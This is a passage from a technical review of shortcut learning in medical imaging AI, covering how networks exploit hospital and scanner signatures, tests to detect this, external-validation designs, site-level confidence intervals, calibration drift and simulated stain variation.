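The classic demonstration comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present, according to the labels, in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. They trained one network design on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. The AUROCs were:

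| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The drops in performance in Indiana were not significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate one.

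The bottom row shows that a pooled test can mislead. The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled images, yet within each hospital it was no better than the network trained there alone. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from comparing patients in different hospitals. A rule that ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the same set. The joint network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was significantly below 0.931 but the highest of the three Indiana results, so the extra data may still have helped.

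Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right, because the tokens differ between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

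The risk remains even when a model is trained and used inside one hospital. Another network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted brightness. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

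They then built five new datasets to vary the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% overall, so only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below uses the formula above to calculate the score from predicting pneumonia using only the hospital.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Pooled internal test | Indiana test |
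|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more informative, whichever hospital had the higher prevalence, which is strong evidence that the networks exploited it. The evidence that they became worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases and the 95% intervals for the best and worst results there overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730). Mount Sinai's labels were also more liberal than the others, because its software counted reports that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Resampling to equalise prevalence did not remove this difference.

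### Four devices of one model

Hospitals differ in patients and procedures as well as machines. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) looked for device-specific signatures in four machines of the same model. In photoacoustic imaging, tissue absorbs laser pulses and gives off ultrasound, which the machine turns into a map of light absorption. The researchers tested three of the machines in a water tank and found differences in sensor noise, laser energy and the signal from the probe's membrane.

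Two of the four machines had also scanned the calves of 295 people, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries. One machine had broken sensors and ring-shaped noise. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers wrote a five-step correction that realigned the early sensors, suppressed the ring noise, averaged repeated frames, filled in the broken sensors from their neighbours and moved the skin to a standard depth.

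They measured the remaining dependence on the device with the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). Let $X$ be a table with one row of image features per person, let $D$ be the column of device labels, and subtract the mean from every column. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{nHSIC} = \frac{\lVert D^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert D^\top D \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 0 if no feature correlates with the device and 1 if the features vary only with the device. The correction lowered it from 0.440 to 0.189. The same measure for health status barely moved, from 0.045 to 0.043, so the correction probably removed little information about the disease.

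A network trained on the corrected images still identified which of the two machines had made each one, with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a 3 mm square of tissue, about 1% of the picture, it reached 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one. Images can have a low nHSIC even when a network can identify the device. With two devices, the numerator of nHSIC depends only on the difference between their average features, and the calculation kept only the components that account for 80% of the variation in the images. A network can use patterns that do not affect the averages, or that lie in the other 20%.

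Next, Bender and colleagues trained disease classifiers at nine levels of correlation between machine and disease. Every training set had 96 people, half of them diseased and half scanned on each machine. The correlation $\varphi$ ran from −1, where one machine had scanned all the patients and the other all the healthy people, through 0 to 1, where the roles were reversed. Classifiers trained at $\varphi = 0$ performed consistently on every test set. Those trained at −0.5 did well only if the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and their AUROC fell steadily as the correlation in the test data weakened or reversed. At ±1 the predictions depended entirely on the machine, but some bias was already evident at 0.25, where 30 of the 48 people scanned on one machine were diseased and 18 of the 48 on the other.

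The device was also much easier to recognise than the disease (AUROC about 0.77), which probably made reliance on the shortcut more likely than it would be in an easier diagnostic task. The two machines that scanned people were different versions of the same scanner model, so some of the signature may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

### Site signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

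Many pathology networks have been trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour slides and genetic data from well over a hundred institutions. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 of its patients across six types of cancer. Tumour stage varied between the contributing sites for all six types. In breast cancer, ancestry, hormone-receptor status and mutations in the gene TP53 also varied between sites.

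A network trained to identify the site reached an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, which suggests that most of the site signature comes from how the slides were prepared and scanned rather than from differences between the patients. Adjusting every slide to a common colour range with software lowered the image network's AUROC, but its average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

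Howard and colleagues then trained networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic features. They compared splits that allowed slides from the same site in both the training and the test data with splits that kept each site entirely in one or the other. Keeping the sites separate lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 features that had been predictable no longer were. The AUROC hardly changed for tumour grade and hormone-receptor status, which have a visible basis in the tissue, but for ancestry in breast cancer it fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance. Slides from unfamiliar sites are also harder to classify, so a fall in AUROC does not always mean that the network had been relying on the site. A fall to near chance, however, suggests that it had used little else.

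Networks can pick up the signature without being trained to. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) took embeddings from a network trained only on everyday photographs and trained a small classifier to identify the site from them. It was right for 70% of slides from the archive's 24 largest contributors. Accuracy rose to 86% with embeddings from a network of the same design trained to classify cancer types on the archive, and the advantage persisted within every cancer type. They conclude that the second network had learned to use the site as a shortcut. That may be so, but training on tissue would also make a network more sensitive to staining in general.

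The signature directly affected image search, which finds the slides most similar to a given one. In one comparison, 10 of the 40 prostate slides came from Pittsburgh. The researchers searched for the five closest matches to each of these 10 slides, and 43 of the 50 results were also from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 that would be expected by chance.

### The tests in order

The developer can run the first test without a network, using the table of labels by site made when comparing the images. Scoring each patient by the disease rate at their site, as in the pneumonia study, gives the AUROC a model could reach by recognising the site alone. A result near 0.5 means that a model would gain little from recognising the site, whereas a result of 0.78 makes a pooled AUROC of 0.80 unimpressive. The same calculation works for department and date. Bender and colleagues point out that a single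 machine drifts as its sensors age, so scanning all the patients before the healthy volunteers can create a shortcut even with one device.

The table shows whether knowing the site would help a model, and a site classifier tests whether a model can detect it. A classifier trained on the images shows whether they contain a signature of the site. One trained on the disease model's embeddings, with the rest of that model frozen, shows whether the signature remains near the end of the network. Souza, Winder and colleagues ran the second test in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, using a network trained on brain scans from 41 centres. The network detected Parkinson's disease with 74% accuracy. A new final layer on the same features identified the centre with 71% accuracy and the scanner type, out of 19, with 79%.

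Such figures need a baseline. The same features gave the patient's sex with 75% accuracy, but 65% of the test patients were men, so always answering "male" would have done nearly as well. Disease can also reveal the site quite legitimately. In the example of hospitals A and B, a perfect disease detector that knows nothing about scanners could assign the diseased to A and the healthy to B, and be right for 72.5% of patients. The classifier should therefore be run separately among the diseased and among the healthy. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, build this condition into their definition of a shortcut, as dependence between embedding and attribute that remains once the label is known. Of the 12 detection methods they tried on artificial data with no shortcut, three raised a false alarm every time, so data with shuffled site labels are a useful check on any detector.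 (The robustness index, covered in a later section on pretrained models, compares how strongly an embedding groups images by medical centre and by biology.)

The third test compares the pooled AUROC with the AUROC within each site. A large gap, such as 0.931 pooled against 0.733 and 0.805 within the sites, means that differences between sites account for much of the pooled figure. The gap does not prove that the network learned the sites' disease rates. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned NIH's rate, yet it scored higher on the pooled images (0.862) than at Mount Sinai (0.802). Perhaps the inpatients at Mount Sinai looked sicker. A good result within a site can still come from a shortcut based on something finer, such as the department.

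Another test is to mask the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis and see whether the model still works. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find five conditions in chest X-rays. For all five, networks trained on whole images did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. A network trained without the rectangle containing the lungs still reached an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia, though only 0.52 on another archive. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases in images without the lungs. Some of the remaining signal may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart can be visible outside the lungs, but the pneumonia result is hard to explain that way.

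Passing a masking test is weaker evidence than failing one. Networks for glaucoma, an eye disease, passed, doing little better than chance without the optic disc. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area for only one class of images, the AUROC of the network trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0, so its output could depend on the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Masking also cannot isolate a signature that covers the whole image. Most regions of a chest X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so the signature remains whether the lungs or everything else is covered. Heatmaps of the regions that influence a prediction cannot isolate scanner noise for the same reason.

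Retraining on data in which the disease is equally common at every site is the most informative of these tests, and the most demanding. In the two-hospital example, this could mean discarding 900 of B's 950 healthy patients. To separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data, the developer should also train a network on an equally large sample that keeps the correlation, and test both networks on the same balanced set. If the balanced network does better, the correlation was hurting performance. The network may well still encode the site's signature after balancing. In the photoacoustic study, the early layers of the disease classifiers still carried more information about the device than about health at $\varphi = 0$.

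One balanced test set is enough to predict performance at other correlations. Suppose a classifier's sensitivity is 0.9 on device 1 and 0.5 on device 2, while its specificity is 0.5 and 0.9. With equal numbers of people per device and per class, a share $(1+\varphi)/2$ of the diseased come from device 1 and the same share of the healthy from device 2. Sensitivity and specificity are then both 0.7 at $\varphi = 0$, 0.8 at 0.5 and 0.6 at −0.5. The classifier is the same in all three cases, and an internal test at 0.5 would make it look better than it is. (Holding out each site in turn, which the next section covers, measures the total loss at an unfamiliar site whatever the cause.)

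### Showing that the model uses the signature

If a classifier can identify the site from a disease model's embeddings, the embeddings contain site information, but the disease prediction may not depend on it, since the final layer may give it no weight. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, wrote that it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information it encodes. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) also distinguishes between encoding and using information about age, race and sex.

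*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), an earlier photoacoustic study, shows why the distinction matters. Knopp and colleagues trained a disease classifier on data in which men and women were equally likely to be ill. A person's sex could still be predicted from the classifier's features with an AUROC of 0.74, but its disease predictions were about equally good however illness was distributed between the sexes in the test set. When a classifier was trained on data in which every patient was a man, its AUROC fell by 0.21 on balanced data. This drop is much better evidence of shortcut learning than the ability to predict sex from the features, which Knopp and colleagues treat as evidence of it.

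Statistical methods can help when no one can obtain new images. Souza and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between true and predicted disease runs through the site predicted from the network's features. The indirect effect through site was about as large as the direct effect (1.499 and 1.490), while the indirect effect through scanner was smaller than the direct one (0.728 and 2.003). However, site and scanner were predicted from the same features as disease, so these predictions could be correlated with the disease prediction without one causing the other. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) intervenes on the network instead. The method trains it to predict the disease and an attribute together, varies how strongly it encodes the attribute, and checks whether the performance gap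 between groups changes. In some cases the gap did not change, so it must have had another cause.

The most direct test changes the signature while keeping the patient the same. The developer can scan the same people or slides on both sites' machines, or edit an image so that only one feature changes. *RoentMod* takes the second approach, adding signs of a disease to healthy chest X-rays and recording which other predictions rise. If the disease model's output shifts with the machine, it depends on the signature. The direction of the shift helps show whether the model learned this from the sites' disease rates. If it did, and hospital A had a higher rate than hospital B in the training data, the model should rate the same patient as more likely to be ill on A's machine. After retraining on data in which B has the higher rate, the shift should reverse. If the direction stays the same, the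 cause is ordinary sensitivity to the scanner, as with the nine lung specimens whose predicted mutation changed between machines, and balancing the training data is unlikely to fix it.

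## Measuring the drop at an unseen site

Anyone who wants to use a model at another hospital needs to know how much worse it will do there, whether or not it relies on a shortcut. Researchers measure this in six main ways, which differ in what changes between the training and test images.

| Design | What it measures | What it mixes together or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of images | Performance on more images from the same patients and sites | Mixes skill at the task with recognition of the patient and the site |
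| Split by patient | Performance on new patients at the training sites | Mixes skill at the task with recognition of the site |
| Leave one site out | Performance at a site that supplied no training data, averaged over sites | Mixes instrument, laboratory, patients, disease rates and labelling |
| External test | Performance of the finished model at another institution | Mixes the same factors, and depends on which institution it is |
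| Same specimen on several instruments | The effect of the instrument | Leaves out staining, patients and labelling |
| Simulated change of known size | The effect of one property of the image | Leaves out everything the simulation does not alter |

A random split can give a misleading test result when each patient contributes many images. One collection that Guo and colleagues used has about 400 patients with 200–600 CT slices each, and neighbouring slices look nearly identical. A random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set, so they split by patient. Many public collections lack the patient identifiers this requires. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from five sources. One source had more recordings than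 patients but no identifiers to show which recordings came from the same patient, and another had 132 recordings with exact duplicates.

Even a careful in-distribution test may not identify the best model for use elsewhere. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 pretrained networks on images of white blood cells from four datasets. They trained a small classifier on each network's embeddings using one dataset and tested it on each of the others, which gave 12 pairs of training and test datasets. In eight of these pairs, the network that did best on the training dataset was not the best on the new one.

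Leaving one site out works as follows. With $S$ sites, the developer trains $S$ networks, each on all the sites but one. If $f_{-s}$ is the network trained without site $s$, and $A_s$ is its AUROC there, the estimate is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} A_s(f_{-s}).$$

The developer must not use the held-out site for any choice, including when to stop training. Leinonen and colleagues compared leaving a source out with repeated random splitting and found that random splitting overestimated performance at a new source, whether the training data came from one source or several. Leaving a source out had almost no bias, though its estimates varied more. The low bias depends on the new site resembling the ones already in the data, and five public archives may not resemble a small rural clinic.

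The drop at a held-out site also partly reflects differences in labelling. One hospital in the heart study coded its diagnoses under a different standard, which had no equivalent for one of the labels. The researchers used a statistical model to fill in that label for abnormal recordings, so some apparent errors at that hospital may come from the labels.

External tests have the same problem, often with fewer patients. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification* reports AUROC losses of 0.107 and 0.080 for two training strategies at an unseen institution. The scanner, the stain and the annotation rules all changed at once, and the test had only 22 patients, too few to tell the two losses apart. Such tests give a realistic picture of performance at one place, but the developer cannot tell from them whether to fix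 the colours, the labels or something else. (The next section covers reviews that collect many external tests.)

Scanning the same specimens on several instruments removes differences between patients from the comparison, provided every instrument scans the same set. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports AUROCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 for a lung cancer network on three scanners, based on 294, 241 and 259 slides respectively. Only 224 slides were in the comparison of all three scanners. The gap of 0.014 between the highest and lowest AUROC is small enough that it could come from differences in which slides were included for each scanner.

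Measuring how much two sites' images differ cannot replace any of these tests. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested detectors of dividing cells on images from four scanners. Detectors trained on one scanner had a mean F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct, of 0.683 on that scanner and 0.325 on a different one. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, based on how easily a classifier tells them apart, did not reflect this drop.

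### Seven datasets, two groups of scanners each

Guo and colleagues applied the same procedure to seven public datasets to compare kinds of imaging. They split each dataset into two groups by scanner manufacturer, then split each group by patient into training (two thirds), validation (one sixth) and test (one sixth) sets. They standardised the pixel values, which should remove simple differences in brightness, then trained one network per group and tested it on both groups. They repeated this with ten random seeds and averaged the AUROCs.

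The table below gives both directions for six of the datasets, with the two groups labelled A and B.

| Task | A / B | Train A, test A | Train A, test B | Train B, test B | Train B, test A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour, MRI | Siemens / other | 0.791 | 0.505 | 0.692 | 0.657 |
| Breast cancer stage, MRI | GE / Siemens | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.791 | 0.796 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | two unnamed makers | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.917 | 0.801 |
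| Malignant lung nodule, CT | GE / other | 0.932 | 0.900 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Head and neck tumour, CT | GE / other | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Virus status of throat tumour, CT | GE / Toshiba | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.725 | 0.738 |

The seventh task was finding kidney tumours in CT. The AUROC of the network trained on other makes of scanner fell from 0.819 to 0.763 on Siemens images. Across all seven datasets, AUROC fell in 11 of the 14 cases. The mean change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT.

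The small drop for CT is based on four datasets, and no CT network lost more than 0.056. It is much less certain whether MRI or X-ray has the larger drop. Without the Siemens-trained prostate network, the mean drop for MRI is 0.034, about half the drop for X-ray, which comes from one dataset. Patients may also differ between the two groups. For example, the prostate scans come from three Dutch centres, so a change of manufacturer could also be a change of hospital.

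The prostate results are also inconsistent. In an additional experiment, Guo and colleagues say that the Siemens-trained network transferred well and the other did not, but the table shows the reverse. If the labels were swapped somewhere, the arithmetic below still holds with the names exchanged, but it would be unwise to conclude anything about Siemens scanners in particular.

### Comparing along rows or down columns

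Here are the prostate results again, with one row for each network and one column for each test set.

| | Siemens test set | Other test set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Trained on other makes | 0.657 | 0.692 |

Guo and colleagues compare along the rows, following each network from familiar to unfamiliar scanners. The Siemens-trained network's score falls by 0.286, while the score of the network trained on other makes falls by 0.035, so the first looks fragile and the second robust. A comparison down the columns shows that each network scores substantially lower on unfamiliar scanners than the network trained on them. On the Siemens test set, the network trained on other makes scores 0.134 less than the Siemens-trained one. On the other test set, the Siemens-trained network scores 0.187 less than the one trained on other makes.

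The two comparisons differ because one test set may be harder than the other for any network. It might contain smaller tumours, blurrier images or less accurate labels. Suppose that the AUROC of a network trained on group $j$ and tested on group $k$ is

$$A_{jk} = m + a_j + b_k + c\,[j=k],$$

where $m$ is a baseline, $a_j$ is how good the network is in general, $b_k$ is how easy the test set is, and $c$ is the benefit of testing on the same group as in training. The bracket is 1 if the groups match and 0 if they do not. The two row differences are then $c + (b_1 - b_2)$ and $c - (b_1 - b_2)$, while the two column differences are $c + (a_1 - a_2)$ and $c - (a_1 - a_2)$. Test difficulty distorts the rows, and the general quality of the networks distorts the columns.

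Averaging the two rows gives $c$, and so does averaging the two columns. For the prostate data, both averages are about 0.16. The Siemens test set comes out about 0.13 easier, and the Siemens-trained network about 0.03 worse in general. This four-part formula fits any four numbers exactly, so these data cannot be used to check whether the effects add up this way. There is independent evidence that some test sets are harder. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), networks that outline tumours did worst on images from one scanner, even though every training set had included images from it.

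A row can also mislead in the other direction, as in the breast data. The Siemens-trained network scored 0.791 on Siemens images and 0.796 on GE images, an apparent gain of 0.005 from changing scanners. But the GE-trained network scored 0.836 on the same GE images, 0.040 higher. The GE images were probably easier. Across runs, the standard deviation on the GE images was about 0.085 for both networks. If the ten runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the 0.040 difference is nearly as large as the difference.

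The row comparison is right for deciding whether to use a finished model at a new site, because patients there will get a network with an AUROC of 0.505 even if the test set is harder. The column comparison is better for finding out whether the change of scanner caused the drop, and how much a hospital could gain by training on its own images. It requires labelled images from the new site and two similarly trained networks. If the local training set is small, the local network will be weak and the foreign one will look better than it should. This may be why the GE-trained network beat the Toshiba-trained one on Toshiba images, 0.751 to 0.725, though the results of those runs also varied widely.

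In a cleaner column comparison, Chai and colleagues scanned the same 112 tumour slides on three makes of scanner, so their training sets differed only in the scanner. They trained classifiers on each set and tested them all on images from one make, Aperio. Four kinds of network, including ResNet50, were noticeably less accurate when trained on scans from another make, but two others, including UNI-v2, stayed accurate with all three training sets.

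### Why sites matter more than images

Ten thousand images from one hospital give a precise estimate of performance at that hospital, but they cannot show how much performance varies from one hospital to the next. Suppose that the true AUROC varies between sites with a standard deviation $\tau$, and that testing on $n$ patients at one site adds a sampling error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The average over $S$ sites then has variance

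$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{S\,n}.$$

Adding patients at each site shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the sampling error at a site with 200 patients is 0.03. Five such sites, with 1,000 patients in all, give a standard error of 0.026. Testing ten times as many patients at the same five sites lowers it only to 0.023, while spreading the original 1,000 patients over 20 sites lowers it to 0.017.

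A confidence interval that resamples individual images ignores the first term and comes out too narrow. The developer should resample sites and patients instead, a procedure known as a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. From the $S$ test sites, draw $S$ at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn site, draw as many patients as the site has, again with replacement, and keep all of a patient's images together.
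3. Compute the AUROC within each drawn site and average over the sites.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

To compare two models, the developer should score both on the same patients in each draw and record the difference. This removes much of the noise, but it works only within a column, where both models are scored on the same test set, because the test sets along a row contain different patients.

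Resampling cannot make up for having very few sites. With two sites, half of the draws contain only one of them. With five, if differences between sites dominate, the interval is still more than a third too narrow. A simple calculation from the site averages is safer. Suppose five held-out sites give AUROCs of 0.90, 0.86, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75. The mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.057. Student's $t$ distribution, which allows for small samples, gives a multiplier of 2.78 for five sites, so the 95% interval for the mean is

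$$0.83 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.83 \pm 0.07.$$

A hospital considering the model cares more about its own result than about the mean. The interval for one new site uses $s\sqrt{1 + 1/5}$ in place of $s/\sqrt{5}$, which gives 0.83 ± 0.17, or from 0.66 to a perfect 1.

Few studies have enough sites even for this calculation. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* acknowledges that its two sites do not capture the range of variation in clinical use. The ten seeds in Guo and colleagues' study cannot replace additional sites, because they show how results vary between training runs on the same data, not between scanners or hospitals.

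### When AUROC holds but the threshold fails

In the earlier example of nuclei that a second scanner made brighter, AUROC stayed perfect while sensitivity at the old cutoff fell to 0. A smaller shift in the scores does less damage. Suppose that healthy patients score 0 on average and sick patients score 2, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a cutoff of 1, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.84, and the AUROC is 0.92. If a second scanner lowers every score by 0.5, the AUROC is still 0.92, but sensitivity falls to 0.69 and specificity rises to 0.93. A third scanner that raises every score by 0.5 has the opposite effect. If a hospital uses the second and third scanners equally and ranks all its patients in one list, the AUROC falls to 0.90, because healthy patients from the third scanner more often outrank sick patients from the second.

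Real systems behave similarly. *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, on prostate cancer, describes scanning the same glass slides on several machines. The model tended to over-diagnose on the darker images from two scanners and under-diagnose on the lighter images from another. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, warn that a new scanner or a software update can change clinically relevant measures even if the model's AUROC generalises. Google's breast screening system had this kind of problem in British clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift and that the threshold needed recalibrating.

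The most thorough controlled evidence is the five-scanner study by Thiringer and colleagues, in which AUROC stayed stable but calibration shifted. The classifiers were trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, using ten different random splits, and tested on slides from one Stockholm hospital. For each pair of scanners, the researchers plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against that on the other. If the scanner made no difference, the points would lie on the diagonal, but for most pairs the average curve departed from it systematically. Two of the scanners were the same Hamamatsu model and served as a control. In the examples shown, predictions from their scans agreed almost perfectly, so rescanning noise alone does not explain the shifts between other pairs. The plots do not include the true diagnosis, so they do not show which scanner's probabilities were more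 accurate.

Thiringer and colleagues also measured how often the classifier gave a slide the same diagnosis on all five scanners, using Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of scanners and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The results ranged from about 0.4 for one network predicting HER2, a protein that guides treatment, to 0.85 for another predicting oestrogen-receptor status. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If scanner pairs agree on 90% of slides and the model calls half of them positive, kappa is 0.8. If it calls only 9% positive, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.39, because two scanners would often agree on "negative" by chance. Only 8.8% of the Stockholm patients were HER2-positive, so part of the low figure may reflect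 this.

Sharma and Tapadiva compared their blood-cell classifiers' probabilities with the correct answers. The expected calibration error averaged 0.004 on held-out images from the training dataset and 0.35 on the other three datasets, where the classifiers were often confidently wrong. The 0.004 may be too low, because without patient identifiers they had to split the data by image rather than by patient. Accuracy also fell sharply on the other three datasets.

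They then tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A larger $T$ makes the predictions less confident. Choosing $T$ on the training dataset lowered the error only from 0.35 to 0.32, because the classifiers were already well calibrated there, so $T$ came out close to 1. Choosing it with labelled images from the new dataset lowered the error to 0.07. Good calibration at the developer's own site is therefore weak evidence of good calibration at the next one.

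A test on several scanners should report sensitivity and specificity for each scanner at a cutoff fixed in advance, along with the average difference between scanners in the score for the same specimen. Correlation is not enough, because scores that are all 0.5 lower on one scanner still correlate perfectly with those from the other. For its bowel cancer tool, *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* reports a correlation of 0.98 between the two scanners and a mean difference of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.09.

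### Simulating a stain of known strength

Rescanning slides is expensive, and restaining them is often impossible. Simulation avoids both steps and lets the developer change one property at a time. Asif and Minhas (2026) increased the strength of 11 kinds of simulated disturbance step by step and tracked the effect on the accuracy of 12 pathology networks. However, it is hard to know whether simulated changes are realistic.

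Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, address this by setting the simulation to stains that they measured on real slides. Their method builds on colour unmixing. For each pixel, with brightness $I$ in the three colour channels and $I_0$ for clear glass,

$$-\log\frac{I}{I_0} \approx i_H\,\mathbf{s}_H + i_E\,\mathbf{s}_E + i_R\,\mathbf{s}_R.$$

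The vectors $\mathbf{s}_H$ and $\mathbf{s}_E$ describe the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, and $i_H$ and $i_E$ give the amount of each. The last term covers any remaining colour. Once software has estimated these quantities, it can change the colours or amounts and rebuild the image without altering the tissue structure.

In the first step of the protocol, the researchers chose four target stains from a reference library they had built from 77 combinations of stain and scanner in the PLISM dataset. The targets were weak staining, strong staining, a pair of dyes with similar colours (5.0 degrees between their vectors) and a pair with distinct colours (15.9 degrees). They then measured the stain on each test slide, using ten small tiles. Finally, they converted every slide to each target and ran the model on the results.

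As a trial, they tested 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, on slides from 738 bowel cancer patients. They had trained 300 of the models themselves, using three pretrained networks and varying the training data and settings. On the original slides, AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. They scored robustness as the gap between a model's best and worst AUROC over the original slides and the four simulations. This gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.079 and correlated only weakly (−0.28) with AUROC on the original slides, so choosing the most accurate model would not reliably give a robust one. Simulated strong staining gave the best result for 127 models, compared with 65 for the original slides. The largest loss in AUROC, nearly 0.08, occurred in the simulation with similar dye colours.

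The test uses the same patients under every stain for every model, so it can distinguish models that an ordinary comparison cannot. Ten models had an AUROC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. The 95% intervals for their AUROCs largely overlapped, running from roughly 0.87 to 0.95 for the three best models of each type. The intervals for the gap were much narrower, with a median width of 0.019 for models built on the pretrained network UNI2-h.

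Schoenpflug and colleagues recommend that a laboratory measure the range of staining on its own routine slides and test a model at the edges of that range. The library's limits may not be wide enough, since the angle between the dye colours reached 23.6 degrees on some of the bowel cancer slides. The simulation also leaves out section thickness, focus and compression, and it handles blood and dead tissue poorly. Because the protocol measures performance by AUROC, it would not detect a shift that moved all of a model's scores together.

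A model can also be insensitive to simulated stain changes and still fail on a real change of instrument. Sharma and Tapadiva found this with DinoBloom, a network pretrained on blood cells, whose performance collapsed on images from a different scanning system. The simulated changes had not reproduced whatever caused the real failure.

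## How large the drops have been

In published radiology studies, models typically lose a few percentage points of performance when tested at an outside institution, and a minority lose far more. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared internal and external test results for 86 algorithms. The external score was lower for 70 (81%). The loss was at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 42 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). They found no study characteristics associated with a larger loss.

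Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reached similar figures in their RAISE review. They searched for deep learning studies published from 2015 to 2019 and kept 535, but only 77 of these allowed a direct comparison between internal and external performance. On average, performance fell by 6%, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. The loss was greater than 10% in 17 of the 77 studies (22%). The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

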